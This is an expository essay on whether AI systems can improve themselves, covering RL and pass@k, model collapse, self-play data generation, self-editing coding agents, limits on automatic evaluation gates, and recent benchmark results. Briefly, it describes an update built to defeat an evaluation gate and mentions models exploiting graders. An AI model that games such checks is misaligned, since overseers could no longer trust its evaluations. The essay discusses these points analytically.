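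These methods work best when a program can check the result. Zeng and colleagues list in-depth research among the tasks whose reward nobody can yet define with a program, and building good environments for such tasks is an open problem. Some parts of AI research, such as training a small language model as fast as possible, are easier to grade. Barber and Denain found that developers already commission environments of this kind.

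### New abilities or more reliable ones

Higher scores after RL could mean that a model can now solve problems that were previously beyond it. Or they could mean that it now solves reliably what it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish the two with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

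pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that before RL, a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@100 is 99.4%. Suppose that after RL it solves half of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 has risen to 45%, while its pass@100 has fallen to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, although it can now solve only half of the problems.

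Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. In several families of models, the RL-trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models solved more when k was large. The base models also already produced the trained models' lines of reasoning some of the time. They concluded that RL of this kind leaves a model within the limits of its base model, while distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, could add new ways of reasoning.

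The way RL works makes this result plausible. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success, so the model will learn little from that problem. Meanwhile, training reinforces the approaches that work on easier problems, and the model may stop trying others.

One objection to the measure is that a base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach a short numerical answer by luck or faulty reasoning, which makes it seem able to solve more problems than it can. This objection applies less to programming problems with thorough tests.

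The more important reply is that the experiments may have stopped too early or used too few kinds of problem. Suppose that training on easier problems raises the success rate on a hard one from one in a thousand to one in twenty. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is then 56%, so RL can start to improve the model on the hard problem too. The NVIDIA researchers who developed ProRL reported that, after much longer training on varied tasks, their model beat its base model even at large k on some tasks, including some that the base model never solved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can go beyond the base model if the training follows a planned order of difficulty, called a curriculum. Training on the mixed environments of Sancaktar and colleagues raised pass@10 even where pass@1 was slightly lower. This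 suggests that variety helps a model keep the ability to solve a wide range of problems, though ten attempts are too few to be sure.

Short RL training on one kind of problem seems mostly to make a model's existing abilities more reliable, and it can reduce the range of problems the model solves. But results from longer training make it hard to maintain that RL can never extend that range. As of late 2026, it is still uncertain how far RL can extend it, and whether it does so on tasks that a program can't grade.

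Reliability alone could matter a great deal for AI research, because projects have many steps. If a project has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete about one project in a million. If RL raises its success rate per step to 95%, it will complete 36% of them. In practice, the model would have gained a new ability, even though it could already do every step some of the time. Higher reliability would not help with a project that includes a step the base model never gets right.

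## Experiments in which models produce their own training data

In most experiments so far, people supplied the text, the problems or the programs that checked the answers. For AI to improve itself with less and less help, each model's output has to be good enough to train a better model, round after round. Small-scale experiments show that this can work when there is a reliable way to check the output. But the gains often shrink within a few rounds, and some models then get worse. No experiment has yet shown self-improvement that reliably speeds up.

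### Whether computing can add information

One objection is that a model can't learn anything new from its own output, since everything in the output came from the model. The mathematical form of this objection is the data-processing inequality. Suppose that W is a fact about the world, X is some data, and Y is anything that a program produces from X alone. Then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

where I(W; X), the mutual information, is the number of bits that X reveals about W. If a model's training data gives no clue to the result of some experiment, the model could write a million pages about the experiment without revealing the result.

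DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess without studying human games. It started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the trained network holds megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces, even though the rules and the learning method are both simple to describe. Because of that simplicity, standard measures of information imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

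The inequality still holds, because it ignores how much computing a learner has to do. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a player with unlimited time would gain nothing from practice, but a player with limited time gains a great deal. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) give another example in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. Suppose a page has 1,024 boxes and one of them contains a mark. The page holds 10 bits of information about the mark's location. A learner with time to look in half of the boxes gets 5.5 bits on average, and a learner who can look in all of them gets 10. More computing gives the learner more information, up to the 10 bits on the page.

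Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes limited computing into account. Among all the programs that run within a time limit, they look for the one that gives the shortest total description of the data:

total length = |P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record whatever the program fails to predict. They call |P| for the best program the data's *epiplexity*. It measures how much structure a learner with that much computing power can find in the data. Whatever is left looks random to that learner.

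To show that computing can create such structure, they trained language models to predict a row of 64 black and white cells after 48 steps. At each step, a rule set each cell's new colour based only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Under one rule, the models soon predicted the result perfectly and had little to learn. Under another, the result looked random and the models made no progress. Under a third, the models kept improving throughout training and absorbed much more structure. All three datasets came from equally simple programs that used the same amount of computing, so computing creates something worth learning only in some cases.

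Rearranging existing data can help too. When Finzi and colleagues put each chess game's final position before its moves, the moves became harder to predict, but the model learned more structure from the same games.

The objection therefore holds for outside facts that the data has no bearing on, but not for consequences that nobody has worked out yet. Mathematics consists mostly of such consequences, and so does much of AI research, because a training run is a computation and a system with enough chips can test a new training method by running it. But such a system can't work out what customers want, or how a drug affects patients, without outside data. Finzi and colleagues also warn that epiplexity, which measures how much structure a model has learned, doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular new task.

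### What happens without a check

If a model trains only to imitate its own output, it has no direction in which to improve. Zenil and colleagues show this with a short calculation. Let Q be the old model's probabilities for each possible text and R the new model's. The new model's average loss on the old one's output is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the randomness of the old model's output, which the new model can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how much the two models differ and is zero only when they are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

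Real successors are inexact copies, because each one trains on a limited sample. Suppose that one phrase in every thousand is "quantum foam". A sample of 1,000 phrases has a 37% chance of not containing it, and a successor that knows only this sample will never use it again. Researchers call the damage that builds up in this way model collapse, and a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues made it widely known. Zenil and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N items from the generation before:

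expected diversity after a round = (1 − 1/N) × diversity before it

Diversity here is the chance that two random items differ. With samples of 100 items, only about 37% of it remains after 100 rounds.

Collapse of this kind requires each generation to throw away the earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models avoid it if developers keep the real data and add the synthetic data to it. Zenil and colleagues' analysis helps to explain why a modest amount of real data is enough. Suppose that a share α of each round's training target comes from real data and the rest from the current model. The difference between the model and the real data after t rounds is then

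initial difference × (1 − α₀) × (1 − α₁) × … × (1 − αₜ₋₁)

If the share of real data falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the initial difference remains after 99 rounds, even though the share eventually becomes tiny. If the share falls faster, from 1/4 to 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the difference never disappears. This calculation leaves out sampling noise, and keeping that noise under control requires larger samples as the share of real data shrinks.

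Model collapse is therefore weak evidence that self-improvement will fail, since developers have no reason to throw away their real data. But in this calculation, real data only limits how far the model drifts from it. For the model to become better than its data, training also needs a check that favours better output.

### Generating, checking and retraining

Most self-training methods repeat the same cycle:

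1. The model writes many answers to each question.
2. A checker scores the answers. It can be a program, another model, or the same model with instructions to judge its own work.
3. The developers keep the answers with high scores, or give them more weight.
4. They train the model on those answers, then start again with the new model.

Training a model on its own approved answers helps only if the checker approves a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right and, when judging them, approves 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 57% of the approved answers are right, and training on them can move the model's accuracy towards 57%. If it approved the same share of both, only 40% of the approved answers would be right, however many it wrote.

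Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation–verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the approved answers − accuracy of all the answers

In the example it is 17 points. They measured it in several families of open models by having each model judge 128 of its own answers to each question.

On school mathematics problems, the smallest models had no gap with almost every method of checking, even though they got some answers right. With the more reliable methods, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining.

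The task mattered as much as the model. On trivia questions, a model with 72 billion weights answered 41% correctly, and judging its own answers added at most 0.3 points. A model that never learned a fact usually can't recognise it either, as one would expect from the data-processing inequality. Sudoku solutions are in principle much easier to check than to find, but this helps only if the model can do the checking. The same large model solved 9% of small Sudoku puzzles and had a gap of 17 points, while smaller models in its family had a gap of about zero.

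When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle on mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar pace in models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. Some of the first round's improvement came from putting answers in the required format rather than from better reasoning. The models also became less likely to produce at least one right answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to identify rare correct answers, so training made them less likely to produce those answers.

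A model therefore soon stops improving by judging its own work. A model with more pretraining starts with a larger gap relative to its errors, but that pretraining has to come from outside the cycle. Song and colleagues also paired models of different sizes. A stronger checker widened the gap, while a stronger writer narrowed it, probably because its mistakes were harder to spot. A loop that relies on a model's judgement can keep improving the model only if the checker improves too.

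### Models that set their own problems

Somebody still has to supply the questions for this cycle. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, avoided this by training one model both to invent programming tasks and to solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out whichever is missing. Running the program shows whether the task makes sense and whether the answer is right.

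The model earns a reward for each correct answer. For each task it invents, the reward is

1 − (its success rate on that task)

except that tasks it always solves or never solves earn nothing. The best tasks to invent are therefore those it solves only occasionally.

Zhao and colleagues started with a model of 7 billion weights that already specialised in programming. Training raised its average score on tests of programming and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best similar model trained on human-written problems. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points even though every training task involved code. Larger models gained more, with the average score rising by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. On tests that resembled the training tasks, the smallest model levelled off, while the larger ones were still improving after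 200 training steps.

Zhao and colleagues trained a general-purpose model with seven billion weights on tasks it invented itself, and found that learning to invent better tasks contributed little to its gains in solving them. The model scored 39.8 before training, 45.4 when they rewarded only its answers, and 46.8 with the full method, which also rewarded the tasks it set. About four fifths of the gain therefore came without any training in how to set tasks. For the improvement to become self-reinforcing, better task-setting would have to contribute more.

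Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, went without an outside checker. They made two copies of a model, a challenger that writes mathematics problems and a solver that answers each one ten times. The solver's most common answer counts as the correct one. The challenger's reward is

1 − 2 × |p − ½|

where p is the share of answers that match the most common one. The reward is highest when half of them do, and there is a penalty for writing near-copies of other problems. The solver then trains on problems where between three and seven of its ten answers agreed.

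A model with four billion weights went through four rounds:

| Round | Average mathematics score | Share of "correct" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% |

More than 80% of the improvement came in the first round, and the fourth round reversed part of it. The most common answer served as the answer key, and it was wrong more often as the problems got harder. These errors can't fully explain the decline, because a smaller model, with 0.6 billion weights, began to decline when 71% of its answer key was right, while the larger one was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that a form of model collapse also contributed. Larger models began to decline later. When a single model both wrote and solved the problems, its score peaked in the first round and then fell, perhaps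 because it was overconfident about problems it had written itself.

A little outside information seems to help. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, gave a system like R-Zero a small number of human problems, some as examples for the challenger and some as training for the solver. They call it R-Few. They compared it with SPICE, which writes its questions from a large collection of documents, and with General-Reasoner, which trained on 232,000 human problems. The averages cover nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

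| Training | Outside source | Model with 4 billion weights | Model with 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Results of running code | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few | 5% of the human problems | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | All of the human problems | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With eight billion weights, R-Few did slightly better than the model that had twenty times as many human problems, but with four billion it did clearly worse. Yu and colleagues also found that the human problems delayed the plateau in progress but did not prevent it.

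The table is a rough comparison, because the figures for Absolute Zero and SPICE come from another paper. It still suggests that a system needs a good source of varied problems as well as a reliable checker. Absolute Zero had a nearly perfect checker but scored slightly below R-Zero, perhaps because it practised only on code, while most of the tests didn't involve code. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes another way to get varied problems. One copy of a model writes questions and another tries to answer them using a search engine, which keeps bringing in new information without people having to write the questions.

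All of these models were small, and short RL training of this kind may mostly make existing abilities more reliable, as in the experiments with human-written problems. The results are good evidence that a model can extend its own training for a while, but much weaker evidence of how long a far larger system could continue.

### Agents that rewrite their own programs

In all these systems, the training procedure stays the same while the model changes. An intelligence explosion would require the procedure itself to improve. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that comes closer to this by editing its own program, including its tools and workflow, while the language model inside it stays the same. Each new version takes a programming test, and the working versions go into an archive. Any version in the archive can become the parent of later ones, so the system can return to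 versions that looked unpromising at first.

Its score on SWE-bench, which tests the ability to fix problems in real software projects, rose from 20% to 50% over a run of about two weeks. Its score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best closed systems of the time still scored higher on SWE-bench.

Editing an agent is a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself. The experiment gives some support for this, because the system outperformed a version in which the agent that made the edits never changed. But this result doesn't show that each improvement made the next one larger or quicker. The underlying language model also stayed the same, which limits how much the agent can improve, and people chose the test and the rules for selecting which agents to edit.

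*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Many systems search automatically for better solutions or agents under fixed rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes. The survey classes these as forerunners of recursive self-improvement. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, the modified agent helps produce the next version.

The agent with the highest score may not produce the best successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a follow-up, therefore evaluates an agent partly by its whole line of descendants.

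To find out whether an improver has improved, researchers need a controlled comparison. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots, sets out what each claim would require:

- *Better behaviour* means that the new robot does its task better than the old one.
- *A better procedure* means that the new training method produces a better robot than the old method does, from the same starting point and with the same resources.
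- *Recursion* means that an improver uses what it has learned from earlier repairs to make a better version of itself. Researchers can test this by having the same improver revise itself once with that knowledge and once without it.

A rising test score shows only that a model's behaviour has improved. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* also requires that the revised improver be kept and reused, and that it then produce larger improvements than its predecessor under comparable conditions.

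*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues, compares evidence from across the field. It concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that existing studies do not establish reliably accelerating improvement. That is a fair reading of these experiments, but most of them changed only one part of a system, on a small budget. A company that can change its models, data and training methods together has many more ways to improve them, so the lack of acceleration in these experiments is only weak evidence that a company wouldn't see any.

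### What the impossibility arguments rule out

Some sceptics argue that no amount of money or scale would make the loop work. The full title of Zenil and colleagues' paper states that self-improvement and the singularity are not near without "symbolic model synthesis", which means building and testing explicit objects such as programs, equations and causal models. The argument applies to a closed loop, in which a model learns to match its own output with no independent check on the result. It does not rule out neural networks, because one that builds and tests such objects is doing symbolic model synthesis.

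Zenil and colleagues accept that their argument doesn't apply to self-play, proof checkers or speed tests for programs, because the standard of success comes from outside the model. They also describe leading models such as Fable and Astra as no longer purely statistical. So their argument doesn't rule out the methods that AI companies use.

A more serious difficulty concerns the evaluator. Chess has a fixed definition of winning, but a system that improves across many fields will sometimes need new tests and may have to write them itself. It could then reward agreement with its own views. The paper does not prove that this must happen, since a system could check its tests against experiments.

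Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that an automatic evaluator can't be perfect. They consider a gate, meaning a program that examines each proposed update to an AI and always finishes with a yes or a no. They prove that no gate can accept every improvement and reject all other updates.

The proof constructs an update that defeats the gate. Suppose that the current AI scores 0 and that a program scores 1 if it prints "1". The proposed update runs the gate on itself, then does the opposite of what the gate expects:

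- If the gate accepts it, the update prints "0". It was not an improvement, so the gate was wrong to accept it.
- If the gate rejects it, the update prints "1". It was an improvement, so the gate was wrong to reject it.

Adding randomness doesn't make such a gate possible, even if the gate is allowed to err on each update with a probability of up to one third. The bad update still exists when the gate is kept secret, although it is harder to find.

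The theorem assumes that the gate must judge every possible update correctly, including updates designed to defeat it. Self-improvement doesn't require such a gate. A gate that accepted only updates mathematically proven to be improvements would never accept a bad one. It would reject infinitely many real improvements, but a system could still make progress with the ones it accepted. Moser and colleagues say that their theorems don't rule out self-improvement. The theorems also don't apply to a gate that consults a person. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a July survey that shares its main title with the September survey, similarly argues that earlier sceptical results don't limit what AI could achieve through bounded self-improvement under human direction.

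The proof also assumes that programs may run for any length of time. With a time limit and a fixed number of proposals, a gate can run every candidate and pick one that scores higher. The trick update no longer works, because it would have to run the gate inside itself and would exceed the time limit. Companies already test their systems with such limits.

But then the gate measures only what happens within the time limit, and Moser and colleagues show that it can therefore make the wrong decision in every round. Suppose an AI can solve all ten problems on a test, but too slowly to finish any in time. Its timed score is 0 and its true score is 10. The first update makes it fast on one problem and unable to solve another, so the timed score rises to 1 while the true score falls to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5, so the AI has lost half its ability even though the gate approved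 every update.

The decline in this example can happen whenever a test leaves out part of what matters, even without any trickery. The example shows that such a decline is possible, but not that it is common. Here the loss would be easy to catch with an occasional test that has a longer time limit. It is harder to guard against when no one knows how to test the missing part, such as whether a research idea will still look important in five years.

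## Where the abilities of today's leading models transfer and where they fail

Most of the models in these experiments were small, and researchers could control what they trained on. The leading models are far more capable, but companies keep their training data secret. When one of them solves an unfamiliar problem, outsiders usually can't tell whether its skill transferred from something quite different or came from practice on thousands of similar problems. Failures are also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the test may have prevented the model from showing it.

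Leading models have solved famous open problems in mathematics, so they must do more than repeat stored answers. They can also work out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle game in fewer moves than most people. They are less dependable at reading images. Their most striking successes come from tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result.

### Mathematics that nobody had solved

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The best score was 2% at the start of 2025, or 24% counting OpenAI's new o3 model, and 40.7% by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) reports that models reached 94% by September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026.

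Leaked answers could partly explain a high score on such a test, but an open problem has no answer to leak. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a paper. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average. Forty-two percent of the results have a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the other proofs and repaired 14.

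djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. In November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. Mathematicians outside the AI companies are getting help as well. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

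Counterexamples made up only 21% of OpenAI's results, although some sceptics had suspected that AI was mainly good at finding them. A counterexample is a single case that disproves a general claim, so a fast enough search might find one without much understanding, whereas a proof usually has to cover infinitely many cases. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade.

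A leading model that solves an open problem in mathematics may still have practised heavily on related work, because mathematics is unusually easy to practise. Its literature is large, and a computer can check a final answer or a formal proof.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described what such practice can produce. He found his favourite trick, which replaces a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considered as far apart as they could be. The model could have learned the trick from his papers, but it still had to identify where else the trick would work.

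Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) argued in August that AI's results were generally either counterexamples or new uses of known techniques. By contrast, Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) refers to the "clever new ideas" in all 372 of the October papers. The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. One of the October papers proves that the Riemann hypothesis has no exceptions in a large part of the region where it could have failed. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving this result without also proving the whole hypothesis.

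Combining known methods can therefore take research a very long way. The small networks that handled new mixtures of familiar directions did something similar on a smaller scale. These results are good evidence for the third link in the chain, from abstraction to original research, at least in a field where models have plenty to read and a reliable way to check their work. They are weaker evidence that models can choose what to work on, because mathematicians had already posed these problems and judged them important.

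### Learning the rules of a new game

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can obtain almost any skill with enough practice data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this definition, a chess program that needed millions of games to play well could be less intelligent than a child who played passably after ten.

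Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how well abilities transfer to new tasks. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The third version consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the games avoid language and outside knowledge so that players can't succeed by remembering facts.

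Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), says that scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, before o3 reached 75.7% that December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The adapter also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses the record when it gets too long. As of December, Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score in the standard set-up, 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% in that set-up and 100% with an adapter.

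The difference between the two set-ups shows how easily a test can understate an ability. OpenAI was puzzled that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly at these simple-looking games even though it had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model's score tripled when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history, so some of what looked like an inability to learn was forgetting. But forgetting can't explain everything, because the best standard score still rose from under 1% to 81.2% in about seven months.

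ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also measured how much experience the model needed. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and the human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the adapter and the most reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games.

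The model's notes suggest how it did this. It recorded each game's rules, the positions of objects and its planned moves in a compact shorthand it had devised. In a separate test where it could also write and run programs, it built a route finder for a maze with guards, added the rules of combat, modelled the moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. This is fairly direct evidence that the model formed rules during play and used them to plan.

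But action efficiency counts only the experience gained inside the game. Chollet's definition also counts the experience a system brings to the game, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games the model had practised. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers report top scores only on unpublished puzzles, to reduce overfitting and leaks, but developers can still train on published puzzles and invent others like them. For instance, o3 had trained on the public practice set for ARC-AGI-1.

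Practice in the right format can greatly improve a model's score. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. That is higher than the winning score on the private leaderboard a year earlier, although a model that small is very unlikely to have broad abilities.

The system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) is better evidence of learning during the test. It used an open language model with 176 billion weights and had no internet access. Its agents tried a few actions at a time, then recorded which rules they had confirmed and which guesses they had ruled out. It reached 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard without changing any weights in response to the test games. But the system also drew on RL, and Frieder attributes the result to many design choices working together,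 so the people who designed the procedure deserve some of the credit.

ARC Prize does not regard these scores as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games are small, always respond in the same way to the same action, and have a fixed goal. AI research, by contrast, involves noisy experiments and often has no agreed end point. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas as well as applying known ones.

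### Easy questions and dependable answers

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of a group of models available in mid-2026 got it wrong. The final test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout.

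The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under a stricter score, a family of four questions counts as solved only if the model answers every question correctly on all four tries. On this measure the same models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

If the tries were independent, a model that got 97% of them right would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did better than this because their errors were concentrated on the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single tries right and answered 97.5% of the questions correctly on all four tries, so its result on a given question, right or wrong, was nearly always the same.

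However, the errors hardly clustered within families. Among the 12 best models, most families with any errors had them in only one of the four questions. A model that lacked the skill would tend to fail the other versions too. These models seem to have a general skill that particular details can disrupt. This would be a milder version of the fractured knowledge that Kumar and colleagues suspect in large models.

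Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with these mistakes than with text, because thinking longer doesn't help much once a model has misread a picture. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort lifted its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

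A smaller share of the wrong answers, 8%, looks like overfitting. In these, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered one. A student who has memorised a famous riddle can make the same mistake by not noticing that a word has changed.

These results don't show that models are less reliable than people, because nobody asked people to repeat the questions. Four people tried each original question, and 90.8% of their answers were right after Kelly and colleagues dropped the questions that more than one of the four got wrong. Someone who made independent slips at that rate would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. There is clearer evidence that people and models do badly on different types of question. Human and model accuracy were negatively correlated across the types (−0.64). People did worst on logical deduction,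 which models almost always solved, while models did poorly at counting objects, which people found easy.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger gap on a harder visual test, which includes counting tangled loops and separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 got 10.6% right and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Those results date from July, and both models have since had successors. Vision is also improving quickly. On the vision families in *Humanity's First Exam*, the strict score rose from 30.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Fable 5.2. Weak vision probably matters less for AI research than for robotics, since most of the research work is in text and code, although researchers do have to read graphs.

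### Tests that wear out

Contamination, a simple form of overfitting, occurs when test problems or their answers get into the training data. The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on bugs from public software projects, where the developers' fixes are also public. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the test had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The leaks raised scores and the faulty checks lowered them, so it is hard to tell whether a given score was too high or too low.

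Keeping test questions secret helps prevent leaks, and Kelly and colleagues have published only about a fifth of theirs. Secrecy helps less when a test measures the wrong thing. An automatic check can confirm that a bug is gone, but software maintainers also reject changes for problems the check can miss, such as code that duplicates existing work or is too tangled to maintain. RL that rewards passing the checks does little to train a model on anything they leave out, even when the model isn't exploiting the grader.

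*FrontierCode 2.0*, a test Cognition launched in October 2026, grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in a comparison Anthropic published in November. A model that does very well on automatic checks may therefore still need people to review and rework much of its code. Part of the gap between this score and a higher one on another test may reflect harder tasks, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to overfitting.

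Readers also have to trust whoever publishes the scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a comparison of archived copies that found OpenAI had changed five figures in its GPT-6 Astra launch post after publishing it. The post's FrontierMath score for a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78%. A gap of a few points between models in a company's own comparison is therefore weak evidence that they differ in ability. The rise on FrontierMath from 2% to 94% is far too large for errors of that size to explain.

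### Whether people still generalise better

In the 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, which he regarded as the most fundamental problem in the field. One of his examples was a model that did well on hard programming tests but struggled with the ordinary task of fixing a bug. It introduced a second bug, and when the user pointed that out, it brought back the first.

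Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning than today's models do, one that AI researchers have yet to find. He accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

The opposing view is that more scale and better training keep removing the failures that critics name. djbinder recalls that a few years ago critics mocked language models for failing to multiply numbers reliably, and Leech and colleagues note that five years ago AI systems struggled with simple primary-school word problems. The ARC-AGI tests were meant to last longer, but models' scores on the newest one rose from under 1% to 81.2% in the year it came out.

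Sutskever's claim is easier to reconcile with this record if we separate training from in-context learning. He was mostly talking about training, in which a model still takes in vastly more text and practice than any person could. The games in ARC-AGI-3 measure in-context learning by a finished model. A model may need thousands of lifetimes of training and still learn a new game in fewer moves than a person. Inefficient training would matter a great deal for self-improvement if each new research method required another large round of training, but it would matter less if the finished model could learn new methods as it worked.

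Targeted training could also explain the record. Once critics name a failure, companies have a reason to build training tasks for it, and the failure may disappear without any broader gain in ability. Each new area of research would then need its own training tasks. If the improvement is general, models should also get better at things that nobody told the companies to fix.

*Humanity's First Exam* offers a partial test of this. Most of its questions remain private, and 16 of the 18 models came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting them. The best of those 16 now answer nearly all the questions correctly. Companies could not have trained their models on the private questions, but they could have trained them on similar ones, since the types of question came from failures that users had shared on social media. Some improvement was also likely by chance, because the questions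 were ones that earlier models had happened to get wrong. Even so, gains this large on unseen questions fit general improvement better than a series of narrow patches.

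## How much AI speeds up AI research, and when the gains would compound

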